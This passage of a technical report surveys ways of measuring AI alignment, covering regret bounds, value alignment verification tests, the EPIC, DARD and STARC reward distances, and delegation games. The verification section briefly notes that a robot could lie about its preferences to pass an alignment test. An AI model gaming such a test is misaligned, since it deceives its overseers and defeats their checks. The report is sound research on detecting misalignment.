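The first and last steps use the limit on disagreement, and the middle step holds because B likes its own favourite at least as much as any other option. So A loses at most 2e by letting B choose (author's own derivation). The factor of 2 arises because B may underrate A's favourite by e and overrate its own by e.

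The middle step holds for any change that B considers no worse, so worst-case regret is also at most 2e. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the same kind of bound for reward functions and arbitrary pairs of policies.

B's and C's utilities differ most at x, by 0.1, so B can lose at most 0.2 when C's objective is pursued. A's and B's utilities differ by 0.95 at y, which gives a limit of 1.9 on A's loss when B's objective is pursued. That limit isn't useful, because A can't lose more than 1 in any case.

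Rescaling the agent's utility first often gives a tighter bound. If we multiply C's utilities by 0.95 and add 0.0725, they differ from B's by exactly 0.0725 at every supplier. Twice this is 0.145, which is B's worst-case regret under C. If we choose the multiplier and constant that make e as small as possible, 2e always equals the worst-case regret (author's own derivation, by linear programming duality, with zero allowed as a multiplier). Worst-case regret therefore measures how closely the agent's utility can be rescaled to match the principal's.

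Small disagreements can add up over a task with many steps. If two reward functions differ by at most d at each step and the discount factor is γ, a policy's returns under the two functions can differ by up to d/(1 − γ). The principal can therefore lose up to 2d/(1 − γ) when the agent optimizes its own reward function instead of the principal's. With d = 0.01, this limit is 0.2 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 2 for a discount factor of 0.99. How serious such a loss is depends on the gap between the best and worst returns the principal could get.

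### Testing an agent with a few questions

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a short test that a human could give any robot to check whether its regret is small. They call a policy *ε-value aligned* if, from every state, its expected return under the human's reward function is within ε of the best possible return. This is stricter than limiting regret from the usual starting state, because the robot must also do well from states it seldom reaches. But ε is in the units of the human's reward function, so a given value means little until the scale of that function is fixed.

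The aim is to find the smallest set of questions that keeps the probability of passing a misaligned robot and the probability of failing an aligned one within small, chosen limits.

If we can only watch which actions a robot takes and know nothing else about it, we cannot verify exact alignment (ε = 0) with a finite number of questions, because the robot may be choosing at random and getting lucky. A robot that picks the right action half the time passes a ten-question test about once in a thousand attempts (author's own arithmetic). Adding questions lowers that probability but never brings it to zero.

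Brown and colleagues get around this with two assumptions. The first is that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes an action optimal under its own reward function. The second is that the human's and the robot's reward functions are both weighted sums of the same known features of a state, such as whether it contains water. These features can be complicated.

Under these assumptions, the robot is exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the human. Sharing one optimal policy isn't enough, because for a robot that is indifferent to everything, every policy is optimal, including the human's best and worst.

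To construct the test, the human works out an optimal policy. In each state, the human compares the best action with each worse one and calculates how much more of each feature the best action would lead to over time, with later steps discounted. For each comparison, these differences must add up to a positive number when multiplied by the robot's weights. Many of these conditions are redundant, so the test keeps only those that the others don't already imply.

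The most direct way for the human to check these conditions is to ask for the robot's weights. The human can also ask for the reward in at most as many states as there are features, and solve for the weights. Questions about the robot's expected returns, or about which of two courses of action it prefers, also work. In one small grid world, the human wants the robot to reach a goal on an island by a short route without entering the water. Two questions are enough to verify any rational robot there: whether it would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and whether it would rather walk on land than enter the water.

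If the human can also design the environments, two are enough to check alignment in every environment with the same states and human reward function. The method resembles the gambles used earlier to find the firm's utility for z. From each state, the robot can stay or accept a gamble between the states the human likes best and least. In one environment the odds are slightly too poor for the human to accept, and in the other they are slightly better than the human would need. A robot that always stays in the first and always gambles in the second must have nearly the same rewards as the human, once both are on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of the 2e bound then limits the human's regret.

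Suppose the firm tests B this way with a tolerance of 0.05. To pass, B must prefer z to a gamble with a 45% chance of x and a 55% chance of y, but z is B's least favourite supplier, so B fails. Passing would have limited the firm's loss to 0.1. The proof shows only that agents who pass are safe, and some safe agents fail. For example, if B tests C with a tolerance of 0.1, C fails because it prefers y to x, yet B's worst-case regret under C is only 0.145, within the 0.2 that the test is meant to guarantee (author's own application). The "two questions" also need more answers than the name suggests, because each requires the robot's choice in every state.

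Brown and colleagues also tried their approach in a driving simulation, where the human and the robot couldn't state their reward functions and could only say which of two trajectories they preferred. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them used only six questions, selected from 100 preferences. In a pilot study with preferences from real people, accuracy fell to 72%. A pilot can't establish how well the method would work in general, but 72% is far below what one would want from a safety certificate. All of these tests rely on the robot answering honestly, so a robot that wanted to pass could lie about its preferences (author's own inference).

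Later papers examine how far this kind of verification can extend. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that any general procedure for certifying highly capable systems must sometimes be wrong, leave cases undecided or take impractically long. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats finite behavioural tests as filters that provide information only about behaviour under the tested conditions. These results don't contradict Brown and colleagues, whose guarantees depend on restricting what kind of agent the robot can be. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, but denies that this guarantees alignment in general.

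Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address a more practical gap, which is that people often can't write down their own reward function. A robot watches a person demonstrate a task and has to judge when it has seen enough. It measures its regret as

(best possible return − robot's return) ÷ (best possible return − return of a random policy)

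This solves the problem of units. A score of 0 means the robot does as well as possible, and 1 means it does only as well as chance. Scores can exceed 1. For example, a random choice of supplier gives the firm 0.5 on average, so choosing y would score 2 (author's own arithmetic).

The robot doesn't know the person's reward function, so it samples many candidates that fit the demonstrations, drawing likelier ones more often. It calculates its regret under each candidate, sorts the results, and picks an upper bound that, with 95% confidence, exceeds its regret under a chosen share of the plausible reward functions. If that share is also 95%, the robot needs at least 59 independent candidates, and with exactly 59 the bound is the highest regret among them (this report's calculation). The robot stops asking for demonstrations when the bound falls below a threshold.

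In a simulated grid of 25 cells with four features, the estimated limits on regret came close to zero after five or six demonstrations, and the true regret was almost always below them. This is encouraging, but the robot calculates these limits using its own model of people, in which they usually choose actions that serve their goals and make mistakes in a particular random pattern. If a person's mistakes follow some other pattern, the robot may be confident about the wrong objective.

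## How can the distance between two reward functions be measured?

Worst-case regret depends on every pair of policies, and a large environment has too many pairs to examine. A distance between reward functions instead compares the two functions directly, and a theorem then gives an upper limit on regret based on that distance.

One way to measure the distance between two reward functions is to divide each by its size and then subtract one from the other. Without the division, a tiny reward function would be numerically close to its own negative. If we measure size by the L2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squares of the rewards for all possible steps, a function and its negative are 2 apart after the division, the maximum distance between two functions of size 1. But two reward functions can be far apart even after this rescaling and still rank all policies in the same order.

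### Potential shaping and S'-redistribution

Suppose the firm asks B to keep a warehouse stocked. If B places an order, the month ends with the warehouse stocked. If not, it ends empty. The discount factor is 0.5, which is steep but keeps the arithmetic simple. Here are three possible reward functions for B (author's own example):

| Start of month | B's action | End of month | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
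| empty | skip | empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| empty | order | stocked | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| stocked | skip | empty | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| stocked | order | stocked | 1 | 0 | 3 |

R1 gives a reward of 1 for every month that ends with stock. R2 gives 2 when an empty warehouse is filled and subtracts 2 when a stocked one runs out. R3 looks perverse because it penalises restocking and gives its largest reward for letting the stock run out. With equal weight on the four rows, R1 has a correlation of 0.71 with R2 and −0.24 with R3, but all three rank every policy in the same order. For example, if B starts with a stocked warehouse, its return from always ordering is 2 higher than its return from never ordering under all three: 2 against 0 for R1, 0 against −2 for R2, and 6 against 4 for R3 (author's own arithmetic).

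R2 and R3 are R1 with *potential shaping*, a technique that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It starts from a potential Φ, which can be any number for each state. Every step from a state s to a state s' then earns an extra

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. An empty warehouse has potential 0 here, and a stocked one has potential 2 in R2 and −4 in R3. Over a long run, whatever the agent receives on entering a state cancels against what it pays on leaving. The only part that remains is the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence.

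If the task ends after finitely many steps, the cancellation requires every terminal state to have zero potential, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. The policies must also have the same distribution of starting states. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that shaping preserves preferences between collections of runs only if they share this distribution. For example, under R3, B gets 4 if it starts with stock and never orders, but 2 if it starts empty and always orders. Under R1 the returns are 0 and 2, so the order reverses (author's own arithmetic).

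Shaping also means that reward functions can differ without any difference in preferences. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that any ball around a reward function, no matter how small, contains different functions that rank all policies identically. But an identical ranking does not guarantee identical training, since designers use shaping to help agents learn faster. The title of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) refers to this distinction. Two agents whose reward functions are at distance zero may therefore behave differently while they are still learning.

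*S'-redistribution* (S' stands for the next state) also leaves the ranking unchanged. It moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Suppose 80% of orders arrive. B could get 1 for each delivery, or 0.8 for each order whether or not it arrives, and each policy's expected return would be the same either way. If a result never happens, its reward can be any number.

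Skalse and colleagues rely on a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. A distance measure therefore doesn't need to ignore any other differences.

### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It begins with canonicalisation, which replaces each reward function R by a version without shaping:

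C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

E stands for an average over random states S and S' and a random action A, all drawn independently. The formula compares each step's reward with the average reward for leaving the same state. If shaping raises the potential of s, the reward for every step out of s falls by the same amount. The average falls by that amount too, so subtracting it cancels the change. Another term cancels changes in the potential of s', and the last term removes any constant.

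In the warehouse, the average reward under R2 is 1 for leaving the empty state, −1 for leaving the stocked state, and 0 overall. The canonical reward for the step from empty to stocked is therefore 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5. R1, R2 and R3 all have the same canonical form, which is 0.5 for any month that ends stocked and −0.5 for any month that ends empty (author's arithmetic).

EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical forms and converts it into a *Pearson distance*:

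distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 when the correlation is 1, 0.71 when it is 0, and 1 when it is −1. The square root makes it a pseudometric, so it obeys the triangle inequality. For a single choice there is no shaping to remove, so EPIC is the Pearson distance between the two agents' utilities. With equal weight on each supplier, the distance is 0.69 between A and B, 0.07 between B and C, and 0.74 between A and C (author's arithmetic).

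Gleave and colleagues deliberately left the environment's transition probabilities out of EPIC's canonicalisation. They give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A until a change in the environment makes A unreachable, and then it goes to C instead of B. Training an agent and watching it in the original environment would not reveal the difference. Similarly, in one of their grid worlds, two reward functions called Path and Cliff lead to the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, but to different ones if the agent may slip. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

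Gleave and colleagues also prove that A's loss when B's optimal policy replaces its own is at most

16K × ‖R_A‖₂ × EPIC distance ÷ (1 − γ)

‖R_A‖₂ is the L2 norm of A's reward function. No step may be more than K times as likely under either agent's optimal policy as under the reference distribution, so K must be large if the reference distribution gives little weight to steps those policies often take. If the reference distribution weights every step equally, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For 32 states and 4 actions, that is 4,096 (author's arithmetic), so the EPIC distance would have to be extremely small for the bound to be of much use to a principal.

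In practice EPIC can do much better than its bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues tested it in a simulated maze where an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They learned reward functions in four ways and measured each one's distance from the true reward, using steps taken by a random policy, by an expert, or by a mixture of the two. They also wrote a fifth function, Mirage, to defeat the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near a false goal, where it gives an even larger reward than at the real one. The last column shows the true return of an agent trained on each function, for which higher is better:

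| Reward function | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
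| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned functions, EPIC gives the right order under all three distributions. The order was the same in a second maze with the wall moved, except that the preference-trained agent did slightly better there than the one trained on labels. But Mirage seems almost perfect unless the reference distribution includes steps near the false goal, which the random policy rarely reaches and the expert has no reason to visit.

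### DARD

EPIC's canonicalisation averages over steps between random pairs of states, including many pairs that no action connects. This is a problem when the reward function is a neural network trained on real experience. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The network will output a number for that step, but the number is close to meaningless because the training data contained no similar steps.

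Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose more realistic steps:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

Here S' is a state reached by taking a random action in s, and S'' is a state reached by taking a random action in s'. Only the last term can still involve impossible steps, because S'' is reachable from s' but not necessarily from S'. DARD then computes the Pearson distance, as EPIC does.

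Wulfe and colleagues compared DARD and EPIC by replacing the reward for every impossible step with random noise. An agent can never receive these rewards, and agents trained on the altered function did about as well as those trained on the true reward, or better. DARD gave a distance of 0 between the altered and true rewards in both test environments. EPIC gave 0.64 and 0.53 with steps from a random policy, not far below its value for unrelated functions.

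The results with learned functions matter more. In a robot-arm task, agents trained on a function learned from reward labels averaged a return of 82.3, compared with 32.8 for agents trained on one learned from preferences. EPIC nevertheless placed the preference-based function closer to the true reward function (0.165, against 0.182 for the label-based one). DARD ordered the two correctly, but its distances of 0.064 and 0.050 barely reflect how much worse the preference-based function was.

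Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly where all nearby steps have almost the same reward, as in robotics with very short time steps, because it then compares mostly noise. They also do not prove a limit on regret. Skalse and colleagues give an example where DARD wrongly assigns a nonzero distance to two reward functions that produce identical preferences. Three states follow each other in a loop, whatever the agent does, and both reward functions give 0 for every possible step but disagree about impossible ones. An agent with either reward function is therefore indifferent among all policies.

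### STARC

Skalse and colleagues' own proposal is a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. Each member works in three steps:

1. Canonicalise each reward function with a linear rule c that gives two functions the same result exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its size according to a norm n.
3. Take the distance m between the two standardised functions.

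As a formula:

d(R₁, R₂) = m(c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂)))

If an agent is indifferent among all policies, c(R) has size zero and the second step leaves it unchanged. STARC therefore still gives a distance in this case, where the correlation is undefined. With the L2 norm for both n and m, an indifferent agent is at distance 1 from any agent with preferences, halfway between full agreement (0) and full opposition (2) (author's own derivation).

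The most practical canonicalisation is *value-adjusted levelling*, or VAL:

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, and S' is the state that action a actually leads to from s. Shaping with potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the effect of shaping on the reward. Averaging over S' removes S'-redistribution, including any reward for impossible results. The result is the advantage of action a, which is how much better it is to take a once and then follow the fixed policy than to follow that policy from the start (author's own observation).

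For R2 in the warehouse, random ordering has an expected return of 1 from the empty state and −1 from the stocked state, so the canonical value of ordering when empty is 2 − 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. R1, R2 and R3 again share one canonical form, with 0.5 for ordering and −0.5 for skipping, so the STARC distance between any two of them is 0.

Suppose B instead dislikes change, and loses 1 whenever the warehouse goes from empty to stocked or back. VAL gives 0.5 for keeping things as they are and −0.5 for changing them. The result agrees with R1 when the warehouse is stocked and opposes it when the warehouse is empty. The two functions are at right angles, and their L2 distance is √2, or about 1.41. If the warehouse is equally likely to start in either state, B is indifferent between always ordering, which is best for the firm, and never ordering, which is worst. The firm's worst-case regret is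 therefore 1, even though the distance is well below its maximum of 2 (author's own arithmetic).

### Limits on regret from above and below

Let J_A and J_B be the expected returns of a policy under the two agents' reward functions. Skalse and colleagues call a distance *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever B likes policy π₂ at least as much as π₁,

J_A(π₁) − J_A(π₂) ≤ U × (max J_A − min J_A) × d(R_A, R_B)

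They call it *complete* if there is also a positive constant L such that some pair of policies of this kind always has

J_A(π₁) − J_A(π₂) ≥ L × (max J_A − min J_A) × d(R_A, R_B)

together with a condition that two agents who are both indifferent to everything are at distance 0. If we divide by A's range, the two inequalities say that

L × distance ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × distance

Every STARC distance is sound and complete. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees low worst-case regret. Completeness means that low worst-case regret guarantees a small distance, so the distance is never large for two agents with nearly the same preferences.

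The proof of soundness applies the 2e argument from the previous section to the two standardised reward functions. Converting the resulting limit back to A's original scale introduces A's range into it, since any two norms on a finite list of numbers differ by at most a constant factor.

To prove completeness, Skalse and colleagues describe each policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it takes each step. Expected return is a linear function of these frequencies. The achievable frequencies fill a solid region, which contains a small ball. If A's and B's standardised functions point in different directions, two policies on opposite sides of the ball have the same expected return under B's function but different returns under A's. The wider the angle between the functions, the more A loses by switching from the policy it prefers to the other.

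For a single choice, the L2 version of STARC is twice the Pearson distance. The suppliers then compare as follows (author's own arithmetic):

| | STARC distance (L2) | Principal's worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| A delegates to B | 1.38 | 0.975 |
| B delegates to C | 0.135 | 0.145 |
| A delegates to C | 1.48 | 1 |

The ratio of regret to distance ranges from 0.68 to 1.07, so the distance is a good guide to regret here. It can be a much worse guide when there are more options. When A and B disagreed about one option in 100, their correlation was 0.94, which corresponds to a STARC distance of 0.34. A's regret was 1, so the theorem's constant, U, must be at least 2.9. With 1,000 options, the distance falls to 0.11 and U must be at least 9 (author's own arithmetic). The theorem guarantees that such a constant exists for each environment, but it can grow with the size of the environment, and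 a principal who doesn't know its value can't tell whether a distance of 0.1 guarantees low regret.

A different norm avoids this problem for single choices. If we divide each agent's utility by its range and define the distance as the largest difference over all options, the 2e argument gives U = 2 for any number of options (author's own derivation). STARC allows this combination of normalisation and distance.

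If two distances d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete, they must agree up to constant factors. Completeness means that L₁ × d₁ is at most the worst-case regret, and soundness means that the regret is at most U₂ × d₂, where L₁ and U₂ are constants, so d₁ can't exceed (U₂/L₁) × d₂. Swapping the two distances gives the opposite bound. The two distances must therefore approach zero together, but they can still disagree about which of two agents is better aligned. For that reason, Skalse and colleagues' conclusion that their paper essentially settles how to measure the distance between reward functions seems too strong to me.

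### Why EPIC is not sound

The example of the tiny reward function and its negative has a less obvious version. In the warehouse, let A's reward function be R1 and B's be its negative, so that the two agents are fully opposed. Now add the same large reward M to both functions whenever a delivery comes that nobody ordered or an order fails to arrive. Neither ever happens in this environment, so A and B are still fully opposed.

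EPIC's canonical forms include the impossible steps, on which A and B agree. If EPIC draws states and actions independently with equal weight, as in Skalse and colleagues' version, the distance between A and B is 1/√(M² + 1). This is 0.10 for M = 10 and 0.01 for M = 100, yet A's worst-case regret is 1 in both cases (author's own arithmetic). No constant U can therefore keep regret at or below U times the distance for every M. VAL ignores the impossible steps, so the L2 version of STARC gives the maximum distance of 2.

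This is consistent with EPIC's regret bound, which multiplies the distance by the size of A's whole reward function, because here that size grows about as fast as the distance shrinks. Skalse and colleagues extend the bound to every pair of policies, but they argue that it measures the loss against the wrong quantity. A principal wants to know what share of the achievable return it might lose, and rewards for events that cannot happen don't affect that share.

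Measuring the Pearson distance only over possible steps would fix this example. Gleave and colleagues allow the reference distribution for the Pearson distance to differ from the one used for canonicalisation, but according to Skalse and colleagues, using different distributions breaks some of EPIC's theoretical results.

EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose two reward functions give a reward only for one action in one state, and that action can lead to state A or state B. The first function gives 1 if the action leads to A and 0.1 if it leads to B, and the second swaps these values. Whatever the environment's transition probabilities, an agent maximizing either function would take that action as often and as early as possible. The two functions therefore rank all policies identically, but EPIC still assigns them a positive distance.

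### A test on random environments

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures, built from different canonicalisations, norms and distances, in 192 random environments with 32 states and 4 actions each. They generated pairs of random reward functions, then moved from one function to the other in 16 steps, because independent random functions are nearly always far apart. This gave 49,152 pairs. For each pair they computed A's regret at B's optimum and B's regret at A's optimum, and correlated the average of the two with each measure:

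| Canonicalisation | L2 for norm and distance | L1 for norm and distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 |

The L1 norm adds up absolute values instead of squares. The original versions of EPIC and DARD use L2, so part of the gap between EPIC's 0.778 and STARC's best result of 0.873 comes from the change of norm. VAL still beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 combinations. Dividing by a norm mattered more than canonicalising. Without the division, the VAL versions had correlations of only 0.14 to 0.17.

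The measure with the highest correlation, 0.876, removed shaping but not S'-redistribution and weighted each step by how likely it was. It wasn't a STARC distance. Full STARC distances ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, so measures that are equivalent up to constant factors can still perform quite differently. The versions that used the largest difference for both norm and distance did relatively badly, although that approach gives the better guarantee for single choices. These results can differ because a correlation over random pairs reflects average accuracy, while a guarantee has to hold even for the worst pair.

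The test favoured STARC in one respect. From any state and action, only about five of the 32 next states had a meaningful probability (author's calculation from the sampling procedure), but the reward functions had random values for all 32. Most of those values were therefore for transitions that almost never happened, and only VAL discards them entirely. The test also measured regret at the optimum, not the worst-case regret that the theorems bound, so the results support STARC as a practical indicator but don't test its guarantee.

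### Choosing between EPIC and STARC

STARC gives a tighter guarantee because it uses the environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect and regret is always zero. A complete distance must therefore be defined for a particular environment, and its guarantee no longer applies if that environment changes.

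In the warehouse with the large shared reward M (author's own example), the firm and B are fully opposed while every order arrives, and STARC correctly treats them as opposed. If half the orders start going missing, both agents will order as often as they can in the hope of a failed delivery, and EPIC's small distance will seem reasonable. The reverse case is more dangerous. If two agents agree about everything that can happen now but disagree about what may become possible later, STARC puts them at distance 0.

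Skalse and colleagues don't regard this as a serious limitation, since one can compute STARC with the transition probabilities of the environment the agent will work in, and VAL only requires sampling from that environment. But this assumes that the principal can foresee the environment. For a specific job under stable conditions, I would use STARC. If one can list the ways conditions may change, my own suggestion is to compute STARC for each case and take the largest distance, which is still a pseudometric. EPIC is more useful when the changes are hard to list and people wrote the reward functions by hand, so that their values for unfamiliar steps are meaningful.

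Researchers continue to use and extend EPIC. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a reward function to minimise its EPIC distance from a target, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) examines how to compare reward functions when few steps have been observed. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends using distances to evaluate reward models when the true reward is available, because this doesn't require training a policy.

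The most discouraging recent result comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which studies methods that improve a reward function by repeatedly revising it. On two sets of simulated tasks, the paper compared each function's EPIC distance from a reference reward with the benchmark score of the agent trained on that function. The rank correlations were −0.08 and +0.08, so the distance barely predicted the score overall, though correlations on individual tasks reached 0.4 in either direction.

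Several things could explain this. The reference distribution consisted of steps taken by a competent policy, the same kind of distribution that made Mirage look perfect. The comparison also included only the best reward function from each round of revision, so it left out the bad ones that would be easiest to detect by distance. EPIC gives only an upper bound on regret, so a reward function can be far from the reference and still train a good agent. Even STARC's lower bound applies to the worst policy change the agent would accept, and the agent may end up with a very different policy. A small distance can reassure a principal if the reference distribution is broad enough, but a large one is weak evidence that the agent will do badly.

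## How can misaligned goals be told apart from incompetence and from conflict between agents?

Reward distances compare objectives, but a principal often notices a problem only when the outcome is bad. The cause may be the agent's objective, its lack of skill, or conflict with other people's agents. To separate these causes, Sourbut and colleagues study *delegation games*, in which several principals each hand their move to their own agent and the agents play against each other. They distinguish problems of control, where an agent fails to act as its principal would want, from problems of cooperation, where the agents fail to work well together. Either kind can come from the agents' objectives or their skill, so there are four things to measure.

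### Two vehicles and two passengers

In the example that Sourbut and colleagues use, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. The autobahn is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront 2, but if both take the same road they lose 3 or 2 respectively to congestion. The passengers have tastes of their own. Each cell gives the payoff for the first car or passenger, then for the second:

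| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so two competent cars both take it. The passengers then get 2 and 3, an average of 2.5. Both would be best off if the first car took the beachfront and the second the autobahn, for an average of 5.

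Changing one thing at a time shows that the main fault is the first car's objective (author's own arithmetic). If the first car had its passenger's objective, it would take the beachfront, and the passengers would get their best outcome. If the second car had its passenger's objective instead, the outcome might not improve, because that passenger is indifferent between the roads while the first car is on the autobahn. If the cars kept their own objectives but agreed to split up, the passengers' average payoff would be 5 or 3, depending on which car took which road, and the cars' average payoff would be 4 either way.

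Incompetence can hide a misaligned objective. If the first car took the beachfront by mistake, both passengers would be happy, and nobody would have a reason to examine its objective.

### Individual alignment and individual capability

To compare a principal with its agent, Sourbut and colleagues first normalise each utility function u:

v = (u − c) ÷ ‖u − c‖

The constant c can be the average utility, the midpoint between best and worst, or anything else that shifts and stretches along with u. The norm ‖·‖ measures size. An agent that is indifferent to everything gets v = 0. If p is the principal's normalised utility and v the agent's, then

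individual alignment = 1 − ½‖p − v‖

The paper's experiments use the average for c and the L2 norm, which makes individual alignment one minus the Pearson distance from the previous section. It is 0.24 for the first car and its passenger and 0.90 for the second pair. For the suppliers, it is 0.31 between A and B and 0.93 between B and C (author's own arithmetic).

The middle of this scale is easy to misread. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, while a correlation of 0 gives a score of 0.29. An indifferent agent scores 0.5, which is higher than an agent whose preferences are unrelated to the principal's (author's own derivation).

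The norm has to be strictly convex, meaning that the size of a sum equals the sum of the sizes only when the two vectors added point in the same direction. Normalised utilities have size 1, so under any norm they are at most 2 apart, and exact opposites are always 2 apart. Strict convexity ensures that no other pair is 2 apart. The largest-difference norm is not strictly convex, and it makes the firm A and the sub-agent C look fully opposed. On a scale from −1 to 1, their utilities for x, y and z are (1, −1, 0) and (0.8, 1, −1). They differ by 2 at y, so their alignment is 0, although both much prefer x to z (author's own arithmetic).

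The same norm also has to be used both to normalise the utilities and to measure the distance between them. Sourbut and colleagues give an example that normalises with the largest-difference norm but measures distance with L2. The utility (−1, 0, 1) is then 2.83 from its exact opposite but 3 from (1, 1, −1), so an agent with partly different preferences would count as more misaligned than a complete opponent.

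These requirements matter for scoring opposition correctly, but the paper's limits on loss hold without them. A principal who only wants to limit its losses can still use the largest-difference norm, which gave the better guarantee for single choices in the previous section.

*Individual capability* is the share of attainable utility that an agent secures for itself. Hold the other agents' strategies fixed, and then

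individual capability = (agent's utility − the lowest it could get) ÷ (the highest it could get − the lowest it could get)

This is Kosoy's score with the agent's own utility in place of the principal's (author's own observation). It doesn't assume any particular reason why an agent falls short, such as random errors or limited computing time. If nothing the agent does affects its own utility, its capability is 1, because every response is a best response.

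Individual capability distinguishes an agent that orders supplier y on purpose from one that orders it by mistake, which Kosoy's score could not do. The firm gets its worst supplier whether B or C orders y. C's capability for ordering y is 1, because y is its favourite, while B's is 0.95, because B prefers x and could have ordered it.

B's case also shows that a loss can have more than one cause. If B had been perfectly competent, it would have ordered x and the firm would have lost nothing. If B had shared the firm's objective and had a capability of 0.95, the firm would have lost at most 5% of its range. The firm loses everything only because B is both slightly incompetent and misaligned (author's own arithmetic).

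### When perfect control still fails

Principals can lose almost everything even when every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and always plays a best response. Sourbut and colleagues prove this using a prisoner's dilemma. If both agents cooperate, each principal gets 0.99. If both defect, each gets 0.01. If only one defects, its principal gets 1 and the other gets 0. Defecting is always better for an agent's own principal, so both defect, and the principals lose 98% of the range between their worst and best payoffs. Moving 0.99 closer to 1 and 0.01 closer to 0 brings the loss as close to 100% as one likes.

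Nothing is wrong between either principal and its agent here. The conflict is between the two sides, and *collective alignment* measures it. The measure compares each agent with a hypothetical agent that wants only the welfare of the whole group, defined as the average of everyone's utility. Let sᵢ be the size of agent i's utility after subtracting its constant, S the sum of these sizes, and μ the sum of the agents' shifted utilities divided by S. Then

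collective alignment = 1 − Σ (sᵢ/S) × ‖μ − vᵢ‖

Agents with stronger preferences count for more because a conflict with them reduces total welfare more. The two cars have a collective alignment of 0.35, and the agents in the prisoner's dilemma have 0.29 (author's own arithmetic, using the L2 norm).

Unlike individual alignment, collective alignment depends on how large each agent's utilities are. If two fully opposed agents have utilities of equal size, their collective alignment is 0. Tripling one agent's utilities raises it to 0.25, although no preference has changed (author's own arithmetic). That would break the first requirement on this report's list, but a measure based on total welfare can hardly avoid it, since adding utilities already assumes a common scale.

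High collective alignment doesn't prevent disasters like the prisoner's dilemma. The proof uses another well-known game, the traveller's dilemma. An airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim between 1 and 99 dollars. If the claims are equal, both owners receive that amount. Otherwise, both receive the lower claim, plus a bonus of 2 dollars for the owner who made it and minus a penalty of 1 dollar for the other.

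The owners want nearly the same thing, since each does well when both claims are high and their payments never differ by more than 3 dollars. But if both name 99, either can get 100 by naming 98 instead. Each has the same incentive to undercut the other at every claim above 1, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 1. Their collective alignment is about 0.94, yet they get 1 dollar each instead of 99 (author's own arithmetic). Sourbut and colleagues show that as the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1 and the loss approaches the whole range.

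What the owners lack is a way to make an agreement that both will keep. *Collective capability* measures how much of the gain from such cooperation a group of agents achieves. Let w₀ be the agents' welfare in their worst Nash equilibrium, w* the highest welfare they could reach, and w_ε the worst welfare that agents of their individual capability could end up with when each plays for itself. Agents with a collective capability of δ achieve at least

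w_ε + δ(w* − w₀)

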